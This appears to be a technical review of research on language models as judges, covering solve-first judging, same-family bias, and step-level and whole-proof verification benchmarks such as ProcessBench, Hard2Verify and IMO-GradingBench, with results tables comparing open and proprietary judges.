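| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lenient | 48 | 20 | 78% | 70.6% | +20.6 points |
| Strict | 25 | 2 | 73% | 92.6% | +42.6 points |

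The strict judge is twice as useful despite being less accurate, because rejecting a correct solution only makes the solver try again, while accepting a wrong one ends the search with a wrong answer. So a judge whose own solutions are often wrong can still be a good filter, as long as its mistakes differ from the solver's.

The study tested verifier gain on 144 pairings of solver and judge, with up to ten attempts per problem. Verifier gain predicted the real improvement, and did so better at ten attempts than at three. The prediction is less safe to rely on for a problem the solver can't solve at all, because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to accept a wrong solution.

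### Why judges accept solutions from their own family

Models benefited least from judging their own solutions and most from judging those of another model family. Better solvers wrongly accepted more solutions from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families.

In a test of 12 models, judges accepted more wrong solutions from solvers whose solutions were similar to their own. The researchers measured similarity by turning the models' solutions into numerical representations of their meaning and comparing each judge's with each solver's. The pattern held even when the two models came from different families, so solving problems in a similar way matters more than belonging to the same family.

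Two mechanisms could produce this. The judge may solve the problem, make the same mistake as the solver and take the matching answers as confirmation. Or it may find familiar reasoning more convincing without solving anything. The similarity scores can't distinguish between the two. The solver's strength may also confound the result, because strong models are likely to resemble each other and Zhou's results show that a strong solver's errors are hard for any judge to catch. Conversely, some of the drop to 17% in Zhou's results may reflect family resemblance as well as the solver's strength, because Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B both come from Alibaba.

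Answer-matching rejects wrong work well when the judge and solver make different mistakes, but models from the same family can share errors. If the judge and solver tend to make the same mistake, telling the judge to solve the problem first will make it approve that mistake with more confidence.

Training a model to reason made the pattern stronger. It raised Qwen3's solving accuracy by 35.4 points, but the trained models wrongly accepted more of their own solutions and were less useful for checking them. They became more useful for checking solutions from other model families. One reason self-checking helped less may be that these models already check their work as they solve a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a model checked its work, but if it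 did, a second check by the same model has fewer errors left to find.

### When solving first should help

None of this evidence comes from changing the judge's solution and seeing whether the verdict changes. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) came closest to a controlled test in *Do Before You Judge*. They had 11 models answer questions in separate calls, then judge three weaker models' answers with and without the judge's own answer as a reference. The judge could reason before its verdict in both conditions.

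On MMLU-Pro, a model judged better using its own answer if it could answer more than about 50% of the questions. Below that, ordinary reasoning worked better. The researchers warn that the threshold will differ on other datasets. The threshold also depends on their measure, ordinary F1, which changes with the share of correct answers in the test.

Lin and colleagues also measured the correlation between a judge's success in judging a question and its ability to answer it, controlling for whether the response was right. That correlation rose by about 0.35 on average when judges used their own answers. For Llama 3.1 405B on MMLU-Pro, it rose from 0.28 to 0.57. A stronger correlation means that the verdict depends more on the judge's own answer, which is harmful when that answer is wrong, so it isn't by itself an improvement in judging. Lin and colleagues present it as a benefit because users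 could then choose a judge by its solving scores. Judges still didn't depend entirely on their own answers, perhaps partly because the prompt told them to solve the question again and because, as Lee and colleagues found, judges sometimes overrule a reference they disagree with.

Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt that forced Qwen2.5-72B to solve each mathematics problem before judging. The model still rejected correct solutions most often on hard problems, and it still accepted wrong solutions more often when they came from strong solvers. The test was meant to check these trends and doesn't show which prompt gave more accurate verdicts.

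No experiment here prevents a judge from solving the problem, but *JEV-as-a-Judge* offers indirect evidence. It compares GPT-6 Astra with JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict with probabilities and writes no text. JEV stayed within about two points of GPT-6 Astra on chat quality, safety and checking answers against supplied evidence, but fell behind on tasks where the judge had to derive something, by 14.3 points on mathematics and 27.6 on logic puzzles. This is only a hint that solving the problem matters most on such tasks, because the two systems differ in much more than whether they can reason before answering.

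Some of the benefit of solving first may come just from writing at length before choosing. Morandi (2026), in *RTLC — Research, Teach-to-Learn, Critique*, told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to explain the material to a beginner before giving its verdict, without specifically telling it to solve the problem. Its accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 64.6% to 74.0%.

These results favour having the judge solve the question first when there is one right answer, the judge can usually find it, and the solver is a different kind of model. The judge should write its solution before it sees the response, as in the MT-Bench test. On problems the judge usually fails, solving first will probably make it reject more correct responses. That may be tolerable in a filter that allows another attempt, but it is unfair in an exam and misleading in a benchmark.

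A judge's solution is also a poor standard when many answers are acceptable. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) tested judges on news summaries and found that giving them one good human summary as a reference led them to flag correct sentences as wrong. A model's own attempt is unlikely to be a safer reference than a good human summary.

Sometimes the judge doesn't need to solve the problem. A completed Sudoku, for example, takes far less work to check than to solve. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found larger gains from verification on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. In *Cliff* (2026), a study of training models on the first mistake in a solution, Qwen3-32B and Gemma3-27B located mistakes reliably even though they were clearly weaker solvers than the best model tested. The simple matching formulas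 underestimate judges in such cases, because a judge can find a bad step without knowing the final answer.

A wrong solution does the most harm inside an optimisation loop. In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026), the judge solved each task once, and an automated search then improved a population of candidates by comparing them with that solution. On a task the judge had solved correctly, the gap between its scores and real correctness disappeared. On a task it had got wrong, one of two runs settled at exactly the judge's own level, 0.667 on hidden checks, while the judge's scores still looked excellent; the other run ended higher. The paper considers this an improvement over a judge with no solution of its own, because the judge's ability at the task at least limits the damage.

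Users without an answer key therefore need a way to tell when the judge's solution is likely to be wrong. Zhou and colleagues estimated difficulty by having a small model solve each problem eight times and measuring how much the answers varied, from 0 if all eight agreed to 1 if all differed. Their main trends held when they used this estimate instead of true success rates. Running the same check on the judge's own solutions could show when to fall back on ordinary reading or a different judge, though they did not test this. The check would miss any mistake that the judge makes every time.

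## Hard2Verify: open and proprietary judges checking Olympiad solutions step by step

Many proofs have no final answer that a judge could compare with its own, so it has to check whether each step follows from the ones before. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models on this task, using Olympiad solutions written by three of the strongest models of the time. The gap between open and proprietary judges had looked smaller on two slightly older tests, which used easier problems.

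### The earlier tests

In *ProcessBench*, from December 2024, the judge reads a mathematics solution divided into steps and must give the number of the first wrong step, or −1 if there is none. The 3,400 solutions come from twelve open-weight models in the Qwen and Llama families. One problem is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 with cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then makes its first error by using cos θ = cos (180° − θ), which lacks a minus sign on the right-hand side. The benchmark ignores everything after the first error because later steps may follow correctly from a wrong number, which makes them hard to label.

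The score is Balanced F1 with a harder condition, since the judge has to name the exact step in a flawed solution.

| Judge | Type | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | proprietary | 87.9% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | open | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | proprietary | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | open | 61.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | open process reward model | 56.5% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | open process reward model | 42.1% |

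QwQ, an open model that reasons at length, beat GPT-4o but scored 16 points below o1-mini. The comparison slightly favoured the open general models, because each of their verdicts was a majority vote over eight attempts, while GPT-4o and o1-mini made one attempt per verdict.

The existing process reward models scored poorly, from 26.6% to 42.1%. Developers had trained several of them on automatic labels. To label a step, a program has a model continue the solution from that point many times and counts how often it reaches the right final answer. A wrong step can get a good label this way, because models sometimes reach right answers through wrong reasoning. The model that scored 56.5% was trained on labels written by people.

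A month later, *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite correct solutions so that they contained particular kinds of error, such as a contradiction between two steps or a missing condition. The judge labels every step. The leading scores were very close: 68.8% for both o1-mini and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0, 68.2% for the open Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, 67.8% for the open DeepSeek-R1 and 66.8% for GPT-4o. People scored 83.8%.

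Song and colleagues' results are more favourable to open process reward models than their conclusion, which is that the best of these models fall short of proprietary general models. The Qwen model beat GPT-4o overall, though the overall score depends partly on flagging redundant steps, which are not false. On the four kinds of error grouped as "soundness", the Qwen model scored 73.9%, higher than any other model tested.

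In both tests, the errors came from fairly weak models or were inserted on purpose, so they were easier to find than those a judge would face at the frontier.

### How Hard2Verify works

Pandit and colleagues collected 80 problems from ten competitions, including the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a step-by-step solution to every problem, without web search or code. After the researchers removed badly formed solutions, 200 remained, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions.

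The team employed 52 annotators, 35 of them with a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. On average, a solution took 90 minutes to grade and 63 minutes to review, and the slowest took up to four hours. The annotators had the official solutions, which the judges didn't see. They could also use software, including language models.

Annotators marked a step wrong if it contained an error or depended on an earlier error. If step 1 states that 1 + 1 = 3, and step 2 adds 5 to get 8, both steps are wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. When a proof left out a whole case, annotators marked its concluding step wrong. The rule follows competition practice, where a proof earns full marks only if every part is right. It also settles how to label the steps after an error, a problem ProcessBench avoids by stopping at the first error.

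It also means that one early mistake can make most of a solution wrong. Annotators marked 780 steps wrong. Judging by the published percentages, these come from 158 solutions, an average of nearly five each, and the other 42 solutions are entirely correct. A judge that misses the original mistake may also miss the errors that follow from it, so the 780 steps provide much less independent evidence than 780 unrelated errors would.

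The benchmark has three tasks:

- **Step level:** the judge gives a verdict on every step.
- **Whole solution:** a program turns those verdicts into one, accepting the solution only if the judge accepted every step.
- **First error:** under a separate prompt, the judge names the first wrong step or answers −1, as in ProcessBench.

Scoring is most lenient on the whole-solution task, because a judge gets credit for rejecting a flawed solution even if the step it marked as wrong was correct. Skywork-PRM-7B rejected only 25.5% of wrong steps but 95.9% of flawed solutions. It also rejected 82% of correct solutions, which made it useless as a judge.

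### Where open and proprietary judges overlap

The table gives results for 11 of the 29 judges. The last three columns are Balanced F1 on each task.

| Judge | Weights | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Step level | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | proprietary | 94.4% | 78.7% | 85.8% | 89.5% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | proprietary | 88.2% | 78.6% | 83.1% | 85.5% | 52.5% |
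| o3 | proprietary | 95.1% | 62.3% | 75.3% | 82.6% | 57.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 94.5% | 61.7% | 74.6% | 83.7% | 60.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | open | 93.1% | 57.3% | 70.9% | 83.3% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 97.4% | 47.7% | 64.0% | 77.9% | 50.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | open | 90.3% | 47.6% | 62.3% | 72.8% | 45.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | proprietary | 97.5% | 43.7% | 60.4% | 73.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | open | 89.5% | 22.1% | 35.5% | 64.9% | 37.3% |
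| GPT-4.1 | proprietary | 98.2% | 14.1% | 24.7% | 33.6% | 21.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | open | 98.4% | 10.1% | 18.4% | 28.2% | 2.5% |

At the step level, the seven proprietary judges averaged 68.0% and the 16 open general models 49.2%. Pandit and colleagues conclude that open judges lag behind "beyond a few standouts". The 19-point gap between the averages doesn't reliably predict how any two models compare. gpt-oss-120b nearly tied with o3 and beat three of the seven proprietary judges. Even the much smaller gpt-oss-20b beat o4-mini, 70.9% to 68.1%. Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 both beat Claude Sonnet 4, which reasoned at length before answering. On whole solutions, only GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than gpt-oss-120b.

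Whether a model reasons at length before answering seems to matter more than whether its weights are open. Among models that don't, the proprietary GPT-4.1 scored 24.7%, about the same as the open Qwen2.5-72B (26.4%) and below the open Kimi K2 (42.8%). The open group's average is low partly because it contains more of these models and more small ones. The two strongest open judges came from OpenAI, so their results are weaker evidence of what other developers of open models could do at the time.

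Scores on the first-error task depended heavily on the prompt. When the researchers used the first step a judge rejected in its step-level verdicts, instead of asking the judge directly for the first error, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5% to 62.8% and gpt-oss-20b from 45.3% to 57.8%. But ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2% to 33.6%.

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer judges on the same solutions in August 2026. They also repeatedly resampled these solutions to estimate how much each score might change with a different sample of 200.

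| Judge | Weights | Step-level Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | proprietary | 83.9% ± 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | proprietary | 73.7% ± 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | proprietary | 71.2% ± 3.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | proprietary | 69.5% ± 3.7 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 69.4% ± 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 66.5% ± 4.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | open | 65.4% ± 4.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | open | 53.8% ± 6.7 |

GPT-5.4 was clearly ahead of every other judge. The best open judge was level with Gemini 3.1 Pro and not reliably worse than either Claude model. With margins of this size, the difference of less than a point between o3 and gpt-oss-120b in the original test is also meaningless.

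The two tables can't be combined, because gpt-oss-120b scored 74.6% in one and 65.4% in the other with the same weights. Wang and colleagues used a prompt that tells the judge to list specific defects and leave out vague ones, so any step the judge doesn't mention counts as accepted. This prompt barely affected GPT-5.4, which scored 85.3% with the original one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 69.5% therefore doesn't show that it judges worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

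### Judges that accept almost every step

The 23 general models in the original test accepted between 84.4% and 98.4% of correct steps, but they rejected anywhere from 10.1% to 78.7% of wrong ones. Good and bad judges therefore differ almost entirely in how well they notice errors, and the weakest approve almost every step.

Song and colleagues had found the same bias in smaller process reward models. ReasonEval-7B accepted 95.5% of correct steps but rejected only 21.2% of wrong ones, compared with 82.9% and 58.2% for GPT-4o. In 2026, Kong and colleagues found that rejecting invalid proofs was still the main difficulty at university level.

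Pandit and colleagues examined some steps that Seed-OSS-36B had wrongly accepted. In a solution to a problem shortlisted for the 2023 Olympiad, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim about polynomials after proving an equality for only one input. An annotator objected that the equality was "not a polynomial identity, so coefficients need not match". For example, x + 1 and 2x are different polynomials, but both equal 2 when x = 1. Seed-OSS-36B approved the step without mentioning the gap. It also approved a proof by cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 had omitted a case.

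Errors of this kind are hard to notice because the judge has to realise that something necessary is missing, even though nothing on the page is plainly false. By contrast, one of the judges in the tests by Wang and colleagues caught a false claim using a single counterexample. The solution claimed that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0, apart from r = 1, has an absolute value below 1. The judge tried k = 2, where the left-hand side factors into (r − 1)(r + 2), so one of the roots is −2.

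The pattern differs from what Zhou and colleagues found on problems with a final answer, where greater difficulty mainly led judges to reject more correct solutions. The format may explain this. A judge that has worked out a different final answer can reject the solution on that basis, whether or not its own answer is right. An open-ended proof often has no final answer to compare, so a judge that finds no mistake accepts it. The solutions in Hard2Verify also came from strong models, whose errors Zhou and colleagues had found harder to catch.

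Pandit and colleagues note that the judges' ranking roughly follows their ability to solve hard problems, and suggest that a judge may need a minimum level of that ability. They didn't measure how well the 29 judges solve these problems, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

### Why the process reward models fell so far

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 78.3% on ProcessBench, a leading result for a process reward model, but only 37.3% on Hard2Verify's first-error task. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scored 32.5% on the same task, and the two Skywork models scored about 8%.

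General models' scores fell by as much or more, with Qwen2.5-72B dropping from 61.2% to 16.4% and Llama-3.3-70B from 58.0% to 2.5%. Qwen's large process reward model scored close to Claude Sonnet 4 on this task and well above GPT-4.1. At the step level, the best process reward model was the 7-billion-parameter UniversalPRM, which scored 60.3%, almost the same as Claude Sonnet 4's 60.4%.

The benchmarks differ in too many ways to identify one cause. Hard2Verify has harder problems, stronger solvers, stricter labels and far more open-ended questions. The open-ended questions may hurt process reward models in particular, since estimating whether a step will lead to the right final answer makes little sense for a proof.

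The researchers describe these models as performing far below random guessing, which they define as 50% on both correct and flawed solutions. That is a fair standard for yes-or-no verdicts but much too high for identifying the first wrong step. A judge choosing at random among nine steps and "no error" would be right about 10% of the time, so 37.3% is poor but well above chance.

The results for process reward models also rest on less data. These models output a number for each step, so the researchers had to set a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. They chose it using 100 of the benchmark's own solutions and found that results could vary considerably with the choice. The rates they published for the Qwen models are consistent with a test on 100 solutions, only 18 of them fully correct.

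ProcessBench is still in use, but a high score on it does not guarantee good performance on hard proofs. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reported that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest overall on ProcessBench among the models compared, and attributed this to the model's large supply of step labels.

A process reward model that is bad at finding errors can still be useful for choosing among solutions. Song and colleagues had seven such models each pick the best of eight solutions to problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Their accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 75.1%, compared with 56.1% for a majority vote among the eight answers. Math-Shepherd-7B, which had the lowest PRMBench score of the seven at 47.0%, chose more accurately than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest at 65.5%.

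### Longer reasoning, repeated verdicts and majority votes

Pandit and colleagues tested whether a judge gives better verdicts when it reasons for longer or when it is asked several times. Raising the reasoning setting from low to high increased the step-level score of gpt-oss-120b from 61.5% to 74.6% and that of gpt-oss-20b from 59.7% to 70.9%. GPT-5 improved by 12.3% in relative terms, which implies a score of about 76% at the low setting, only slightly better than gpt-oss-120b at the high setting.

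For the other approach, they collected 32 sets of verdicts on each solution from gpt-oss-20b at the low setting. They drew between 4 and 16 sets at a time and took a majority vote on each step. Voting barely changed the score, which stayed far below the score at the high setting.

Hard2Verify suggests that checking a proof is a sequential task, so spending more time on each step helps more than several rushed readings. That may be true, but later work shows that the majority rule causes much of the trouble. Suppose the invented judge from earlier, which now accepts 95% of correct steps and rejects 30% of wrong ones, checks each step three times, and its errors are independent between runs.

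| Rule | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 30% | 45.6% |
| Majority of three runs | 99.3% | 21.6% | 35.5% |
| Reject if any run rejects | 85.7% | 65.7% | 74.4% |

When most runs miss an error, a majority vote overrules the run that caught it. Rejecting a step if any run objects would catch that error, but it would also reject more correct steps. Both effects are smaller in practice than they would be if runs were independent, because some errors are caught in every run and others in none.

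Wang and colleagues found the same pattern with real judges. They had five open models check the Hard2Verify solutions independently, and the best one scored 65.4%. A majority vote scored 54.9% and caught only 38.2% of the wrong steps, because the judges rarely flagged exactly the same ones. Rejecting every step that any judge had flagged scored 79.4%. The researchers' method, in which the judges debate their findings under a moderator, scored 80.8%, so most of the gain over the best single model came from pooling the objections.

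Discussion also helps when the judges are all runs of the same model. Three runs of the open model gpt-oss-120b scored between 67.3% and 69.3% alone and 82.3% after discussion, close to GPT-5.4's 83.9%. Checking all 200 solutions this way cost $12.35, while a single pass by Claude Opus 4.6 cost $79.13 and scored 73.7%. However, the discussion is slow, and the researchers warn that this may rule it out for some kinds of training.

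The single-objection rule also works on whole proofs. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, had a judge check the full proof, then each half, then each quarter, and reject the proof as soon as any check found a flaw. On 1,000 Olympiad proofs graded by people, this raised GPT-5-mini's Balanced F1 from 76.8% to 83.3% but lowered the share of correct proofs it accepted from 91.7% to 85.0%.

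Grading errors account for some of that fall. Huang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5 had rejected a proof that the graders had passed. GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed in nine cases and a minor slip in another nine, and its objection was baseless in two. For the small open Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. These proofs came from a different benchmark, but Hard2Verify's labels may also contain mistakes that lower the best judges' scores, despite three rounds of review.

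### Whether checking is easier than writing

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 both wrote the solutions and judged them, so Pandit and colleagues could compare how well each model solves problems with how well it judges solutions. For each problem, they compared the share of a model's steps that were correct with the share of those same steps that it later judged correctly. Judging accuracy was higher on nearly every problem. Pandit and colleagues find this encouraging because it suggests that a reliable judge may not need to be as capable as the model it checks.

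But this comparison is an easy test. If a judge accepts every step, its share of right verdicts equals the share of steps that are correct. The judging share is higher whenever the model rejects more wrong steps than correct ones. On the benchmark as a whole, GPT-4.1 would easily pass this test despite missing about six out of seven errors. It rejected about 110 of the 780 wrong steps and 19 of the 1,080 correct ones, so 63% of its verdicts were right, while 58% of the steps were correct. The result shows that the three models' objections carry information about which steps are wrong, but not that a weak model can safely check a strong one.

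The ranking is also harder to interpret because some models judged their own solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of its own correct steps but only 85.1% of GPT-5's, and it caught a smaller share of its own errors than of the other models'. Its errors were hard for GPT-5 too, which caught a smaller share of errors in Gemini's solutions than in any other model's. Claude Sonnet 4's errors were the easiest for all three models to catch. It wrote 72 of the 200 solutions, and only four of those 72 were entirely correct, so a benchmark with fewer of its solutions would probably have been harder for every judge.

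## Grading proofs with and without a reference solution: two comparisons from 2026

The judges in Hard2Verify did not have the official solutions that the human annotators used. Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much a reference solution matters when open and proprietary judges grade whole proofs. In April, Naik and colleagues tested judges without a reference and found that the open-weight models did worse than the proprietary ones. Four months later, Grayzel (2026) gave every judge a reference in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* and found that the best open models did about as well as the proprietary ones, at a small fraction of the cost.

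### IMO-GradingBench and the Open Proof Corpus

Both studies use IMO-GradingBench, which Luong and colleagues published in November 2025. It contains 1,000 proofs that Google's internal models wrote for 30 problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). Human experts gave each proof between 0 and 7 points. Luong and colleagues sorted the grades into four classes (7, 4 to 6, 1 to 3, and 0) and chose proofs to make the classes about equal in size.

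In the original test, a judge saw only the problem and the proof and had to name the class. Guessing would score about 25%. OpenAI's o3 did best, at 54.0%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.3%. Gemini appeared to grade much better on a related set of proofs when it also had a reference solution and grading guidelines. Its average grades for 14 models had a correlation of at least 0.93 with the human averages. The reference doesn't explain all of the apparent improvement, because averaging over 30 problems cancels out many errors in individual grades.

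*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier and larger collection, with 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen graders with olympiad backgrounds labelled the proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two graders, who worked separately and agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each grader was wrong about 5% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² ≈ 0.905), so even a flawless judge would match only about 95% of the labels.

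The researchers used 1,733 of these proofs to train an open 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding it for matching the human label. The trained judge, OPC-R1-8B, scored 88.1% on 292 test proofs by majority vote over five runs, up from 71.3% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 88.1% and GPT-5 scored 90.8%, with margins of error of about four points. The gain was much smaller on undergraduate problems, which were almost entirely absent from the training data. On those problems, OPC-R1-8B scored 77.0%, compared with 72.4% for the model before training and 84.0% for GPT-5.

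Part of the gain may come from superficial cues. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a program that accepted a proof only if it contained a row of three hyphens and its problem didn't mention a triangle. The program scored 65.1% on the same test set, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 61.4%. Models often fail at geometry, and OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more correct proofs than the others, tend to separate sections with hyphens.

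### Judging without a reference

Naik and colleagues compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four open-weight models: gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3.5-122B. They withheld reference solutions because someone checking new mathematics wouldn't have one. They used IMO-GradingBench and two smaller sets of competition proofs, ProofArena and ProofBench. ProofBench comes from *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025). Where proofs had a mark out of 7, only a 7 counted as correct.

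Averaged over the three datasets and three prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which the paper describes as a gap of about 10 points. Self-consistency over three runs differed more, with the open models up to about 25% less consistent than the proprietary ones. The most consistent open model, Qwen3.5-122B, scored 7.6 points below the least consistent proprietary setting.

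Most of this gap came from the open models accepting flawed proofs, an error the paper calls a false negative. Their false acceptance rate was on average 13.3 points higher than that of the proprietary models, while the false rejection rates differed by only 1.1 points. Weak judges on Hard2Verify had also tended toward false acceptance.

The prompt could matter more than the model. Under one of the three prompts, GIMO, the judge must check every step strictly, act as a "verifier, NOT a solver" and leave gaps unfilled. With this prompt, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy at high reasoning fell by 27.3 points. Mahdavi and colleagues had seen the same trade-off with gpt-oss-120b on an earlier version of the ProofArena proofs. With a more lenient prompt, the model accepted 99% of the correct proofs, but only 46%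 of the proofs it accepted were correct. With GIMO, it accepted only 45% of the correct proofs, but 94% of the proofs it accepted were correct.

The main comparison also put the open models at a disadvantage. Naik and colleagues ran the proprietary models at both low and high reasoning settings, but ran the open models at high reasoning only in a side test on 400 proofs. High reasoning made the open models more accurate and more consistent, so some of the gap between them and the proprietary models comes from the difference in settings.

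### Repeating the error and repairing the proof

The researchers read proofs that the judges had wrongly accepted and found two common patterns. In the first, the judge repeats the faulty step and approves it. In one case, gpt-oss-120b reproduced a proof's invalid combination of two inequalities without testing it. The GIMO prompt gives a simple example of such an error, concluding from A > B and C > D that A − C > B − D. Since 5 > 4 and 3 > 1, this rule would give 2 > 3. The formula looks like ordinary algebra, so a judge that only restates it can easily miss the problem.

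In the second pattern, the judge silently repairs the proof. Suppose a proof claims that n² + n is even for every whole number n but covers only even n. The claim is true and the odd case is easy, so a capable judge may work out that case itself and then accept the proof as if the proof had included it. In the published example, a proof's case analysis was incomplete, and gpt-oss-120b invented the missing justification.

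Solve-first judging could make silent repair more likely, because the judge will already have written out the missing argument. Neither study tests this.

### The prompt search

To find out whether gpt-oss-120b could detect the errors at all, Naik and colleagues took 140 flawed and 60 correct proofs from IMO-GradingBench. GPT-5 mini, which had the reference solution and marking scheme, described the error in each flawed proof. The coding agent Claude Code then repeatedly revised a set of prompts, trying to get at least one of them to lead gpt-oss-120b to each error. A rejection counted only if a separate call confirmed that gpt-oss-120b had found the error GPT-5 mini described.

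The search produced 12 prompts that together found all but three of the 140 errors (the paper's introduction says all but five). The strictest prompt alone found 108. One of the prompts uses silent repair by telling the judge to try to fix the proof and to reject it if it needed fixing.

These results are good evidence that the model can recognise most of the errors, but weaker evidence of how well it would judge new proofs. The search used the same 140 proofs that supplied the final count, and the researchers checked only 15 of GPT-5 mini's descriptions. Some prompts also look fitted to particular proofs, such as one with a warning about false lemmas on splitting trees (a kind of network) by removing an edge. Qwen3.5-35B found only 90 of the errors with the same prompts. Rejecting a proof whenever any of the 12 prompts produced an objection would also reject many correct proofs, because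 individual prompts led to the rejection of up to 37.3% of them.

A second search therefore aimed for balanced accuracy and ended with an ensemble of 12 calls to the same model. Five calls use the same general grading prompt, and the other seven each use a different specialised prompt. One of those seven checks whether the conditions of every theorem hold, and another compares what the problem asks with what the proof establishes. The ensemble accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 calls accept it.

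According to the paper, the ensemble improved the open models by up to 9.1% in balanced accuracy and 15.9% in self-consistency. However, the paper's figures for Qwen3.5-35B on ProofBench show a slightly larger accuracy gain, from 75.5% to 85.2%, which put the model ahead of both proprietary judges on that dataset. The model's self-consistency there rose from 76.8% to 92.0%. The search used only gpt-oss-120b, so the prompts evidently work on other models too.

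On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble accepted 14% of the flawed proofs and rejected 14% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning also accepted 14% of the flawed proofs, but GPT-5.2 at high reasoning accepted only 5%.

### Better instructions or more computation

Naik and colleagues conclude that the small models already had the mathematical ability and needed better prompts to use it. But the ensemble makes 12 calls where an ordinary judge makes one, so the extra computation might explain the gain. Two control tests, on Qwen3.5-35B and gpt-oss-120b, examine this possibility.

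In one control, the judge ran the best single prompt 12 times. The researchers gave this control an advantage by choosing its voting threshold after seeing the results, but the varied ensemble still did better on accuracy and consistency. In the other control, they merged all the instructions into one long prompt and ran it once, which did about as well as the ordinary prompt.

Repetition alone is not enough, and some arithmetic helps explain why. Suppose the 12 calls are independent. If a judge accepts a particular flawed proof half the time, the chance that at least 8 calls accept it is 19%. If the judge accepts the proof 80% of the time, the chance rises to 93%. Voting therefore makes errors less likely when the judge's verdicts are evenly split, but more likely when the judge accepts the flawed proof on most calls. A different prompt can change how likely the judge is to accept the proof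 on each call.

The controls therefore support the claim that varied instructions bring out some ability that a single prompt misses, but computation may still play a large role. In the side test, gpt-oss-120b with high reasoning alone matched or beat gpt-oss-120b with the ensemble alone on balanced accuracy. The researchers didn't run GPT-5.2 or Gemini with the ensemble, which might have improved them too. The results show that twelve carefully designed calls to an open model can sometimes match one ordinary call to a proprietary model, which may be all a user needs, but they don't show that the two models are equally able.

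### Judging with a reference

Grayzel gave each judge the problem, the reference solution and the proof, but not the marking scheme. The judges could award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points, and a 6 or 7 counted as a pass. The main comparison covers 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench that were not used to choose the three open judges. Agreement is the share of proofs on which the judge's pass-or-fail decision matched the human graders' decision. The next three columns are calculated from the published agreement and F1 scores.

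| Judge | Agreement | Passing proofs accepted | Failing proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b (open) | 87.5% | 91.2% | 86.0% | 88.6% | $0.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 86.0% | 78.9% | 88.8% | 83.9% | $0.70 |
| Gemma-4-31B (open) | 79.5% | 91.2% | 74.8% | 83.0% | $0.71 |
| Majority of the three open judges | 85.5% | 89.5% | 83.9% | 86.7% | $1.73 |
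| Claude Opus 4.7 (proprietary) | 85.5% | 93.0% | 82.5% | 87.7% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default reasoning (proprietary) | 84.0% | 94.7% | 79.7% | 87.2% | $7.07 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high reasoning (proprietary) | 84.0% | 89.5% | 81.8% | 85.6% | $28.61 |
| Rejecting every proof | 71.5% | 0% | 100% | 50% | $0 |

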